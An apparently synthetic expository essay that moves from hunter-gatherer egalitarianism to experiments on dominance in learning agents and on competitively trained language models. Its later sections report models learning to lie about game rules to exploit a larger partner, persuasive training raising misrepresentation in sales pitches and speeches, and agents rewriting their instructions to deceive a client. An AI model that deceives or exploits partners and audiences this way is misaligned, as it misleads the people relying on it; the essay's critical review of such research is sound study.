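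If nearly all early societies were egalitarian, people might have evolved a specific preference for equality. If early societies varied, selection would have favoured people who could adjust to whichever power structure they were in, and Singh and Glowacki think this flexibility explains why people still look for chances to dominate. Neither side in this dispute has direct evidence of the psychology of people who lived 50,000 years ago.

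### Equal in what, and for whom?

Singh and Glowacki point out that researchers use "egalitarian" to mean two things. Woodburn used it to mean that people had similar resources, and Boehm used it to mean that nobody could coerce anyone else. A group may have one without the other. For example, a powerful chief could divide food equally, while people free from coercion could still have unequal amounts of food because some hunt better than others. In research on the effects of power, freedom from coercion is the cause and equal shares are one possible effect, so combining them in one measure would assume the link being tested.

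Both kinds of equality often apply only among people of the same age and sex. In many mobile hunter-gatherer societies, a coalition of older men has ritual or political authority over everyone else. Reproduction can be extremely unequal even when food is shared. Hart and Pilling reported in 1960 that among the Tiwi of northern Australia, some older men had many wives, while young men usually had none.

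This limits what reverse dominance can explain. A coalition can stop any one man from ruling while its members together rule women and younger men. Female bonobos in one community similarly gained enough power through coalitions to outrank every male. Millidge's condition that a coalition can overrule any individual therefore protects only those the coalition is willing to defend.

Coercion also occurs within the same age and sex group. Garfield and colleagues studied 59 societies, 13 of them foraging, and found coercive leaders among the foragers, though less often than in the other societies. Shamans and other religious specialists often gained political power because people believed they had supernatural abilities. They held this power by controlling information, or at least what others believed, and people could not easily escape it by using weapons or moving to empty land.

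### Norms that follow the setting

People with the same evolved abilities have lived both as equals and as masters and slaves. Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli make this point in *Institutionalized Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* by noting how late stratified societies appeared, much as Summers did. The change looks like a conditional response, in which people share power when they have to and take more when they can.

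But an adult who grew up in a despotic society may have acquired a lasting disposition to dominate, even if a child with the same genes would have learned to share elsewhere. Comparing societies cannot rule this out. Better evidence comes from people who lived under two arrangements, such as those who accepted the orders of a military society during a buffalo hunt and then went back to managing their own affairs. This suggests that people can hold different norms for different settings and switch between them. But the switch followed rules everyone knew, so it does not show what people would do if their power changed unexpectedly.

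Experiments with the ultimatum game come closer to testing what people carry into a new situation. An experimenter gives a sum of money to one person, the proposer, who offers any part of it to a second person. If the second person accepts, they split the money as proposed, and otherwise neither gets anything. They play once and never learn each other's identity, so nobody can ridicule, desert or attack a stingy proposer. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but in industrial societies people often refuse offers below 25% of the sum, and proposers commonly offer half.

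Gintis and colleagues summarise a study that took the game to 15 small-scale societies. The results varied widely, and often resembled everyday life:

| Society | Everyday practice | Behaviour in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aché, Paraguay | Share meat and honey equally among the whole group | Most proposers offered half or more |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by strict rules | Average offer of 58% |
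| Au and Gnau, Papua New Guinea | Compete for status by giving gifts | Offers above half were common, and people refused high and low offers about equally often |

The Machiguenga of Peru provide the most direct test of restraint. Almost three-quarters of their proposers offered a quarter or less, and responders refused only one of 70 offers. Proposers could have kept nearly everything, yet they gave away an average of 27.5%. Some may have feared a refusal or doubted that the game was really anonymous. Even so, proposers seem to have shown more restraint than the other player's power required.

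People may be more likely to apply a norm to a new task when it resembles a familiar one. The Orma of Kenya have a custom called Harambee, in which households contribute to shared projects such as building a school. In a laboratory game about contributing to a common fund, people with more cattle gave more, as they did in real life. In the ultimatum game, which did not seem to resemble anything in their daily lives, wealthier and poorer people behaved alike, so the Orma were not following a general rule that the rich should give more. An artificial agent might likewise share in games that resemble its training and take what it can in others. Testing it only on similar games could lead evaluators to mistake a narrow habit for a general disposition.

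A whole society's norms can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Bowles and Fochesato suggest that a culture of "aggressive egalitarianism" may have prevented lasting wealth inequality until the Late Neolithic, long after farming began. Inequality then endured because new farming technology made material wealth more valuable relative to labour, and because elites concentrated power in early states. The delay could mean that for many generations egalitarian norms restrained people who stood to gain from breaking them. It could also mean that early farming gave nobody enough power to overcome their neighbours' resistance, in which case the norms had not yet been seriously tested.

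## Small learning agents: hierarchies that emerge and inequalities that are built in

Researchers can start a group of artificial agents from scratch hundreds of times and decide what each agent can do to the others. Nobody can do this with a human society, for example by rerunning the settlement of the Northwest Coast to see whether the same families would end up with the best fishing sites. Most of the experiments below date from 2017 to 2024 and used networks that are tiny by today's standards, so they are outdated as a measure of what AI agents can do. They are still useful because the researchers knew exactly who had power over whom during training.

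### Pecking orders among equals

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained groups of six agents with identical abilities. In each episode, the program paired the agents at random, and each pair played one round of the game Chicken. An agent could play "hawk" and fight for the prize, or play "dove" and yield.

| | Second player yields | Second player fights |
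| --- | --- | --- |
| First player yields | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| First player fights | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

The only thing an agent observed was its opponent's identity, a number that stayed the same throughout training.

These payoffs make equality unstable. If the opponent fights with probability *p*, fighting earns 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* on average, and yielding earns −2*p*. Fighting is therefore better when

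$$5 - 15p > -2p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \tfrac{5}{13} \approx 0.38$$

An untrained agent that acts at random fights half the time, so both members of a pair begin by learning to yield. Once one of them fights less than 38% of the time, the other does better by fighting, and as it fights more often, the first has more reason to yield. A small accidental difference can grow until one agent nearly always fights and the other nearly always yields.

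The 300 groups that Rachum and colleagues trained settled into 248 different hierarchies, and no hierarchy appeared in more than three groups. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

Which agent came out on top seems to have been a matter of chance. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and picking a ranking at random for each group would produce about as many different hierarchies as the experiment did. But chance doesn't explain the lack of cycles, since only about 2% of groups would have had a hierarchy without cycles if each of the 15 pairs had settled its relationship by a separate coin toss. One likely reason is that an agent uses the same network against all its opponents, so learning to fight one makes it readier to fight the next. The DomWorld simulation of primates has a similar winner effect as a built-in rule. Stable hierarchies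 can also form without learning from reward. Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, produced them among agents that followed fixed rules and inherited their abilities with mutations.

Dominance raises a pair's combined reward. When one agent fights and the other yields, they get 3 in total, compared with 0 if both yield and −20 if both fight. But the dominant agent gets 5 and the subordinate gets −2, slightly worse than the −1.75 it would average if both acted at random. The subordinate would be better off if both yielded, but it cannot bring this about, because it would get −10 if it fought back. The arrangement is therefore both coordination and exploitation, even though the rules of the game give both agents equal power.

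Two people playing this game repeatedly could take turns winning and average 1.5 each. Agents in the experiment, Chicken Coop, can't do this because each sees only its opponent's number and can't tell who yielded last time. If two such agents behave alike, the best they can average is about 0.17 each, by fighting roughly one time in nine, and even that is unstable because each could gain by fighting more. The experiment therefore shows what equals learn when the fair and productive solution is unavailable, not that they prefer hierarchy to fairness. Of Millidge's conditions, Chicken Coop has equal power but no communication and no memory of earlier rounds.

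Agents need to recognise their opponents to form a hierarchy. Rachum and colleagues replaced the number identifying the opponent with a random one in a growing share of episodes. As the number became less reliable, the two members of a pair differed less in how often they fought, because an agent that cannot tell its opponents apart has to treat them all alike.

The resemblance to real animals is suggestive but limited. In groups of 12 agents and groups of 12 male mice, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a cycle. But the researchers had chosen the learning rate that made the agents look most like the mice. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, agents that had seemed settled in one rank later moved to another.

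### Keeping others out of the orchard

In Chicken, the prize is the same size whatever the players do. In the orchard game of Perolat and colleagues, overharvesting destroys future apples, so a player can gain by keeping others away from the trees. The player can do this with the beam, which removes its target for 25 steps of a 1,000-step game, but using it takes time the player could have spent eating.

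When every player had a beam, groups went through three phases. For about the first 900 games, the players got better at finding apples and used the beam less and less, because it gained them nothing while apples were plentiful. Then they became so efficient that they stripped the orchard partway through each game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. After about 1,500 games, they learned that removing a rival left more apples for the shooter. They first shot rivals when apples were scarce, and later even when apples were abundant. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

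The recovery happened because some of the players were out of the game at any moment, which gave the apples time to grow back, and not because the players showed restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, groups often exhausted the orchard before the game ended. Restraint doesn't explain the peace of the first phase either, since the players had nothing to gain by shooting.

Late in training, a player that used its beam earned more than one that didn't, however many of the others used theirs. Each player therefore had an incentive to use its beam, but the group as a whole would have earned the most if seven members had not used theirs.

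Perolat and colleagues then gave all the players beams but changed the map. Walls divided the orchard into four regions, and the number of entrances determined how easily one player could hold a region against the rest. Rewards were more unequal where regions were easier to hold.

| Map | Did the most successful early learner keep its lead? |
| --- | --- |
| One entrance to each region, all regions alike | For a long time, but the others caught up |
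| One entrance to each region, one region richer | Yes, the others never caught up |
| Several entrances to each region | It had no special lead |
| No inner walls | It had no special lead |

This resembles the pattern among hunter-gatherers on the Pacific coast, where inequality was associated with food that was concentrated in a few places. The players all had the same beam, but a narrow entrance made it more effective for whoever was already inside, so their power was unequal. The inequality lasted only when there was a better region to hold.

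It is less clear how much the territory holders exploited the others. When only one player was armed, it exploited the other eleven by shutting them out of its territory if they would have done better sharing the whole orchard. But much of the gap in rewards arose because the eleven failed to restrain one another in the much larger area left to them.

### Strong agents and whose reward they count

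Differences in physical ability can have the same effect as a beam. In *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath (2022) trained three agents that earned rewards by reaching any of three landmarks. One agent moved so slowly that it might not reach a landmark before the episode ended. When each agent learned only from its own reward, the fast agents pushed the slow one away from a landmark if it was in their way. The slow agent eventually earned less than it had early in training, when all three moved more or less at random.

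Haeri and colleagues then changed whose rewards counted. They calculated each agent's training reward by multiplying the rewards of everyone it was supposed to care about, so one agent's failure could bring the product close to zero. When every agent's reward counted for everyone, a fast agent learned to push the slow one to a landmark before going to its own. The fast agents earned less than when they were selfish, and all three agents ended up with similar rewards.

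In an "authoritarian" version, the fast agents learned from their own rewards and the slow agent's, while the slow agent learned only from its own. The fast agents again helped the slow one, but they gave no help to a slow agent that ranked below the others in such a hierarchy. Their physical advantage was the same throughout, and what training rewarded determined whether they used it to shove a weaker agent aside or carry it along. The agent with the most privileges also need not have the most power of its own. The slow "monarch" had privileges that came entirely from the designers, who had made its success part of the others' rewards.

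### Envy and guilt as training signals

A designer who wants cooperation could reward agents for caring about equality in general instead of choosing whom each should help. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, did this with a formula that economists had used to explain human behaviour in laboratory games. For agent *i* in a group of *N*, it subtracts two penalties from the reward:

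$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

The α penalty applies when others have more than the agent, and Hughes and colleagues compare it to envy. The β penalty applies when the agent has more than others, and they compare it to guilt. Agents rarely eat at the same instant, so both penalties use a running total of each agent's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade.

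Envy and guilt helped with different problems. In a game called Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In groups of five guilty agents, two learned to clean regularly, whereas envy did not increase cooperation. In Harvest, a version of the orchard game, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five could keep the orchard going by fining agents that ate too much. Each fine took 1 point from the envious agent and 50 from its target, so the group preserved its apples but lost a huge amount of reward.

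Both methods have a weakness when power is unequal. Guilt worked only when enough members of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are "quite exploitable". An agent without guilt can leave the cleaning to those that have it. Envy can be destructive if one agent starts out richer. In a small game with two separate rooms, one agent had twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer one could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Ordinary agents had no reason to press the button, since doing so gained them no apples, but envious ones learned to.

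Hughes and colleagues noted that designers would need to take particular care in games with unequal outcomes. Demir and colleagues examine such games in their study of asymmetric dilemmas.

### When equal rewards are the wrong target

Demir and colleagues made four unequal versions of two games, Coins and a ten-agent version of Harvest. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. A standard agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Agents therefore cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

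They began with plain Q-learning, without any reward for fairness.

| Version | How the agents differ | What agents learned from their own reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coins, unequal rewards | One agent earns 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5, with penalties scaled to match | Both took coins of either colour |
| Coins, spawn advantage | After one agent takes a coin of the other's colour, only its own colour appears for 25 steps | Both took coins of either colour, and the agent with the supposed advantage earned less |
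| Harvest, unequal rewards | Five agents earn 0.5 per apple and five earn 1.5 | They overharvested, and the low earners shot more |
| Harvest, wide beam | Five agents have a wider beam | They fought a lot, and the wide beams were more effective |

The wide-beam result fits the simple hypothesis, since the agents with more force used it to greater effect. The other three results fit less well. In Harvest with unequal rewards, every agent had the same beam, and the poorer agents were more aggressive.

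In Coins with unequal rewards, neither agent profited from taking the other's coins. If each takes one coin of each colour, the low earner gains 0.5 twice and loses 1, while the high earner gains 1.5 twice and loses 3, so both end up with nothing. If each instead takes two coins of its own colour, the low earner gets 1 and the high earner gets 3. Taking the other's coins is therefore mutual defection between unequal agents rather than exploitation, because neither profits from it.

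The designers gave one agent apparent power over the supply of coins, but this spawn advantage backfired because using it made the agent vulnerable. When the advantaged agent takes a coin of the other's colour, all the coins that appear for the next 25 steps are its own colour. During that time, it can't hurt the other agent by taking coins, but it loses 2 points for every coin the other agent takes. A naive learner would struggle to avoid this, because it gets a point for the first coin immediately and has to work out that the same action led to the later losses.

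Demir and colleagues next added inequity aversion. In Harvest with unequal rewards, this penalises agents for a gap they did not create. Take their settings of α = 3 and β = 0.05, ignore the running totals, and let every agent eat one apple. A low earner gets 0.5 but falls 1 point behind each of the five high earners, so its training reward is

$$0.5 - \tfrac{3}{9}(5 \times 1) \approx -1.17$$

A high earner ends up with a reward of about 1.47. All ten agents behave identically, but the penalty leaves half of them with a negative reward. In the experiment, the low earners stopped moving and the high earners ate all the apples.

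Another method, social value orientation, rewards an agent for keeping its income in line with the average income of the others. This gave the low earners a reason to attack, because removing a richer agent narrows the gap as effectively as earning more does. Low and high earners fired about equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game, which suggests that the low earners were targeting them in particular.

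The correction has three parts. The most important idea is to measure each agent's income on its own scale, from the lowest to the highest running total it has had so far:

$$\hat{e} = \frac{e - e_{\min}}{e_{\max} - e_{\min}}$$

One prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both prisoners stay silent, he gets six years and his partner gets one. His possible sentences run from five to eight years, and his partner's run from zero to three. Each prisoner's sentence is therefore two-thirds of the way from the worst to the best on his own scale, so neither has reason for envy or guilt.

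Demir and colleagues also gave each agent its own weight for the fairness penalty, so that agents with more effect on their surroundings would face a stricter standard. In Harvest, this weight was 1.5 times as large for the high earners and the wide-beam agents. Finally, agents compared themselves with those they could see and exchanged estimates about the rest, instead of having constant access to everyone's rewards.

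With corrected inequity aversion, both agents in Coins with unequal rewards learned to collect only their own colour. In Harvest with unequal rewards, the low earners started moving again, both kinds of agent cooperated and there was less shooting. In the wide-beam version, ordinary inequity aversion had already made the group more peaceful and productive, but it had widened the gap between wide-beam and standard agents. Corrected inequity aversion removed the gap and reduced the fighting further.

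These results support the claim that a fairness rule designed for equals can make unequal agents behave worse. They are weaker evidence about which part of the correction matters, because the main comparison introduced all three parts together. Setting the weights also required judgement. In Coins, the agent with the spawn advantage had a lower weight than its standard partner, although the principle was to hold advantaged agents to a higher standard. The lower weight makes sense if the advantage was really a handicap, but a designer would have to know this in advance.

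Measuring each agent on its own scale also builds in an assumption about fairness. An agent that has always been poor has a low maximum, so a small income can put it near the top of its scale. If it was poor because a stronger agent took its food throughout training, the method could treat the situation as fair. This problem does not arise where Demir and colleagues used the method, because the designers had fixed the differences in reward. It might arise in Harvest, where agents with wide beams can reduce what the others earn.

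### Learning whom to punish

A fairness penalty affects each agent separately, but a norm depends on agents punishing one another, which they also have to learn.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained groups of 12 agents to forage for berries, with eight agents playing at a time. Berries were worth 4 points each, but one of the 24 types was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, its later berries became worth only 1 point, and by then it had usually eaten many others. Agents in groups without rules never learned to avoid the poison.

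In other groups, eating a poisonous berry changed the agent's colour in everyone else's view. Any agent could fire a punishing beam, and the payoffs depended on whether the target had this mark:

| Target | Effect on punisher | Effect on target | Effect on group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The agents stopped most of their mistaken punishing early on, then got better at catching marked agents, and only later started avoiding the forbidden berry. This order makes sense for agents that learn from reward, because breaking a rule brings no penalty until others can enforce it.

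A third set of groups also had a "silly rule" that marked agents for eating a harmless type of berry. These groups avoided poison better than groups with only the useful rule. Their total reward was higher in the middle of training, but this benefit did not last. Unlike some groups with a single rule, they never relapsed into punishing unmarked agents. Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, attribute the benefit to the extra opportunities a silly rule gives agents to learn how to enforce rules in general.

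The agents coordinated on a norm, but the researchers supplied both the norm and the motive for enforcing it. The environment marked certain agents and rewarded others for hitting them, so the agents did not have to agree on what was wrong or give anything up to punish it.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), each agent had a second network that learned, from a public record of who had zapped whom, to predict which behaviour the group would punish. The agent received a bonus for zapping when this network predicted disapproval and a penalty for zapping when it did not. This reward scheme built in the drive to punish along with the group, but the group's own history determined which behaviour it punished.

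In one of their two games, berries of a given colour grew faster the more common that colour was, so the group gained by planting a single colour. Half the agents preferred red berries and the other half green. Planting also took time away from eating, so each agent had a reason to leave it to others. Groups with the norm-learning network settled on one colour more often, and earned more, than groups of ordinary learners.

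Sometimes the agents settled on blue, which none of them preferred. If early in training some agents happened to plant blue and punish those that didn't, the networks learned this as the group's standard and every agent began enforcing it. The rankings in Chicken Coop also grew from early accidents into stable arrangements, but the blue norm could leave every agent worse off than a different norm would.

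Norm-learning agents zapped one another about as often as ordinary learners did in the berry game, and more often in a cleaning game. But the norms changed whom they zapped. In the berry game, they punished planting the wrong colour or not planting at all more than they punished planting the dominant colour.

Enforcement was also fragile. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the prediction networks from learning after a set number of steps. When the networks kept learning in the cleaning game, rewards rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once nobody breaks the rule, the network gets no new examples of punishment for breaking it and may stop predicting the group's disapproval.

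Both punishment experiments gave every agent the same ability to punish, so they can't show what unequal power does to a norm. In the second, agents zap one another to win food as well as to enforce standards, and the public record does not separate the two. If one agent had a stronger beam, it might zap more often and so contribute more of the record. The others could then learn to treat whatever behaviour that agent zapped others for as an offence against the group.

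### New partners in the same game

Most of these experiments tested agents only in the game and group where they had learned, so they can't show whether training produced a disposition.

| Experiment | Exploitation or coordination? | Test outside the original training conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rachum and colleagues, Chicken Coop | Both at once | New partners, same game |
| Perolat and colleagues, orchard | Exclusion, with some exploitation likely | None |
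| Haeri and colleagues, landmarks | Exploitation by selfish agents, help under shared rewards | None beyond random starting positions |
| Hughes and colleagues, envy and guilt | Coordination, though guilty agents are open to exploitation | None |
| Demir and colleagues, unequal agents | Mostly mutual defection, then coordination under the corrected reward | None |
| Köster and colleagues, silly rules | Coordination on rules the designers supplied | None |
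| Vinitsky and colleagues, public sanctions | Coordination, sometimes on a norm nobody prefers | None |

The exception is a second experiment by Rachum and colleagues, who put some agents from a trained group with untrained newcomers and then trained the newcomers. To test whether the old hierarchy had passed to the new group, they looked only at relations between pairs of newcomers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of these relations matched the old hierarchy, compared with 50% expected by chance.

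The newcomers could learn their places because each took over the identity number of an agent that had left. Experienced agents fought the new number 3 if they had dominated the old one, and yielded otherwise. A newcomer that kept meeting resistance learned to yield, and apparently did so with other newcomers too. A hierarchy that began by accident can therefore outlast most of the agents that created it, much as the mild habits of the Forest Troop baboons outlasted the males that started them.

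This is cultural transmission, but it is weak evidence of a disposition to dominate. The experienced agents could see only their partners' numbers, and the new partners had the old numbers, so the experienced agents couldn't tell that anything had changed. A harder test would swap the numbers of the highest- and lowest-ranking agents, so that the others began fighting the former leader and yielding to the former subordinate. If the former leader gave way after a few losses, it would have learned its place in the hierarchy, but if it kept fighting at −10 a round long after the others had stopped yielding, it would have learned something closer to a disposition.

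## Language models trained in competition with one another

The small agents in Chicken Coop and the orchard began training with no habits. A language model begins with many habits learned from human text, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful and honest. Those habits might persist when selfishness earns more reward, or training for that reward might gradually remove them.

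### Greed between equals

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games. Each game lasts ten rounds and gives its two players the same powers.

- The repeated prisoner's dilemma pays 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. The prompt calls the moves A and B and never names the game, so that a model cannot simply recall advice about it.
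- In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both know the values. They ask for as much of each item as they like, and if they ask for too much between them, the game divides it in proportion to their requests.
- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. They send one message each before making their requests, and afterwards both see the hands and the requests.

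In Trust-and-Split, players earn less on average when both are greedy. If both ask for all ten coins, they get five each, so the player with the winning hand earns 50 points and the other earns 5, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other earns 100. Each player holds the winning hand about half the time, so both then average 50. A player who breaks this arrangement gains 5 points, and its partner loses 50.

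Piche and colleagues began with naive training, in which copies of a model played each other, each for its own reward. The algorithm made a move more likely if it led to more points than the model got in other games with the same starting conditions. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first did better than constant defection but then drifted towards it. In the other two games, the Qwen models improved for a while before they collapsed into asking for everything. The Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play, so they may never have been cooperative in those games.

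Naive learning is a likely cause of the drift, since a naive learner does not use retaliation to teach its partner to cooperate. Impatience does not explain the drift, because cooperation can last with these prisoner's dilemma scores if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5, and the training used 0.9.

Two greedy players would both do better by cooperating, so neither is exploiting the other. Piche and colleagues trained another set of models on the two players' combined reward, and in Trust-and-Split these models shared almost perfectly with each other. When they played the greedy models, the greedy models exploited them, averaging 50.6 points a round to their 17.5. The greedy models had trained only against copies of themselves, so their behaviour carried over to new partners.

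The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against OpenAI's far larger GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more at the large one's expense. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and its partner held rock, it would claim that scissors beats rock, so the coins were worth more to it and its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and reasoned about the arithmetic instead. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended similarly. Both fixed models ran at low reasoning effort and might have noticed the lie with more reasoning.

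When the models played against copies of themselves, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for every coin. A model learned to lie only when it trained against a partner that would believe it. These tests changed the partner but not the game, so they show a strategy that works on several kinds of partner, but not whether a model that is greedy for coins would be greedy for anything else.

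### Training a model to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues then tried Advantage Alignment, a method that three of them had helped develop for small networks. Like LOLA, it accounts for how partners respond to what happens to them. LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of weights. Advantage Alignment only changes the number by which training strengthens or weakens each action.

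That number is normally the action's advantage, meaning how much better the player did than it would have expected to do on average. Write $A^1_t$ for player 1's advantage in round *t* and $A^2_t$ for its partner's. Advantage Alignment replaces $A^1_t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

The term $A^1_t$ on its own would be naive training. In the added part, $A^2_t$ records whether the round went well or badly for the partner. The sum records how well player 1 did in earlier rounds, and the discount factor γ makes recent rounds count more. The number β sets the strength of the whole addition. Because the method multiplies the partner's result by player 1's own history, the addition works in four ways:

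| Player 1's earlier rounds | Effect on an action that helps the partner | Effect on an action that hurts the partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better than expected | Strengthens it | Weakens it |
| Worse than expected | Weakens it | Strengthens it |

The settings for the prisoner's dilemma are β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Suppose player 1's only earlier round went 2 points better than expected, and it now defects, gaining 1 point while its partner loses 3. Naive training would strengthen defection by 1. The added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−3) × (0.9 × 2) = −2.43, which brings the total to −1.43, so training makes the player less likely to defect after a good round. If the earlier round had gone 2 points worse than expected, the added term would be +2.43, and training would strengthen the defection as a punishment.

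The formula is based on the idea that a partner tends to choose actions it expects to bring a high reward. Player 1 can therefore encourage good treatment by raising the partner's reward for it and lowering the reward for bad treatment.

Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model this way eight times per game, each time with different random numbers. For half of the games, on average, its opponent was an earlier version of itself, so that it would not adapt only to its latest habits. These are the average scores per round in Trust-and-Split:

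| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on combined reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on combined reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The reciprocating models cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy ones. When Piche and colleagues trained a new naive learner against a reciprocating model, the learner came to cooperate, although the same kind of learner had exploited GPT-OSS-120B. Both opponents had fixed weights, so retaliation protected the reciprocating model, not further training. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat produced roughly the right behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, but not robust cooperation in the other two games.

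Two of the eight runs behind the last row of the table had turned greedy, which may explain why the models appear to exploit partners that never retaliate. If those two runs treated cooperative partners as the naive models did, the other six averaged about 43 points and their partners about 44, so the gap disappears. In Split No-Comm, the same correction leaves a gap of about 131 to 114, so models trained to reciprocate still seem to have taken something extra from these partners.

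Setting β to zero turned every run greedy, even with earlier versions as opponents, so the added term was necessary, though it was not always enough. Besides the failed Qwen runs, all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed text, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model. The method also needs both players' rewards during training, which rival companies might not want to share. The reciprocating models too learned a strategy that holds up against new partners, but Piche and colleagues tested them only in the games they had trained on, so there is no evidence that the strategy extends to new tasks.

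### Competing for an audience

In these games, a player could gain only at its partner's expense or with its partner's help. Businesses and politicians usually compete for the approval of customers or voters, and misleading them may be an easy way to win it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

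A model wrote two versions of a text about each product, candidate or article, and 20 people, simulated by GPT-4o-mini from short biographies, chose between them. El and Zou compared two ways of training the model on these choices. Rejection fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the more popular version and the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each person thought of the two versions.

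The models then generated about 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked them for problems. The table shows both results where the two training methods differed.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3–1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4–2.6% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7% | 29.9–30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5–25.0% |
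| Figures in speeches that are not in the source | 5.7% | 7.0–7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% | 1.7–1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2–1.4% |
| Figures in posts that are not in the source | 1.7% | 4.0–4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5–6.6% |

Problems became more common after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was Llama's posts, which contained fewer invented figures. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone, and another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

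The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which make some small changes look large. The 57% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation is an increase from nine pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two Llama models trained by different methods. The model with the 6.3% sales gain had only a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation.

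El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Counting each training method separately, problems increased in 18 of 20 cases with the first audience and 13 of 20 with the second. The increases in misrepresentation and populist language are the dependable results, because they occurred every time with both audiences. With the second audience, invented figures in posts and encouragement of unsafe acts fell more often than they rose.

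Real people also chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing, but not that people chose them because of the false claims.

How much competition this experiment involves is debatable. Both versions come from the same model, and neither responds to the other, so the training would look the same if the goal were only to please an audience. What the models learned carried over to new products and candidates within a task. El and Zou did not test whether a model trained to sell products also becomes less truthful when it has nothing to sell, which it would if training had given it a disposition to deceive.

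### Rewriting instructions instead of weights

An agent can also adapt to competition while its weights stay the same. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents revised their own written instructions after competing for contracts. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet the terms.

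GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. It also acted as an auditor, comparing the bidders' statements with their true costs and abilities. After a five-round session, an agent reflected on the session and rewrote its instructions once.

Even without permission to deceive, the agents stated a falsehood in 84% to 94% of their initial sessions, depending on the model. After the rewrite, the range was 90% to 98%. The share of turns that contained a falsehood rose more, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. Reflection therefore strengthened a tendency to deceive that the agents already had. The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but a single revision is not enough to show that a strategy is stable.

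GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 48%, but this increase is hard to interpret. The 6% comes from contests in which each bidder made one proposal. The client was told to pick one of the two bidders, yet together they won at most 16% of those contests. If the client always picked one of two equal bidders, each would win about half the time, so the 48% need not reflect any special skill at deception.

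Ying and colleagues tested whether instructions that agents had developed in one scenario worked in nine others. When the researchers had encouraged deception while the instructions were being rewritten, agents running on Gemini and Qwen won in all nine. When they had encouraged honesty, Qwen's success rate was 67%. They conclude that deception is a general skill, while honesty has to fit the situation.

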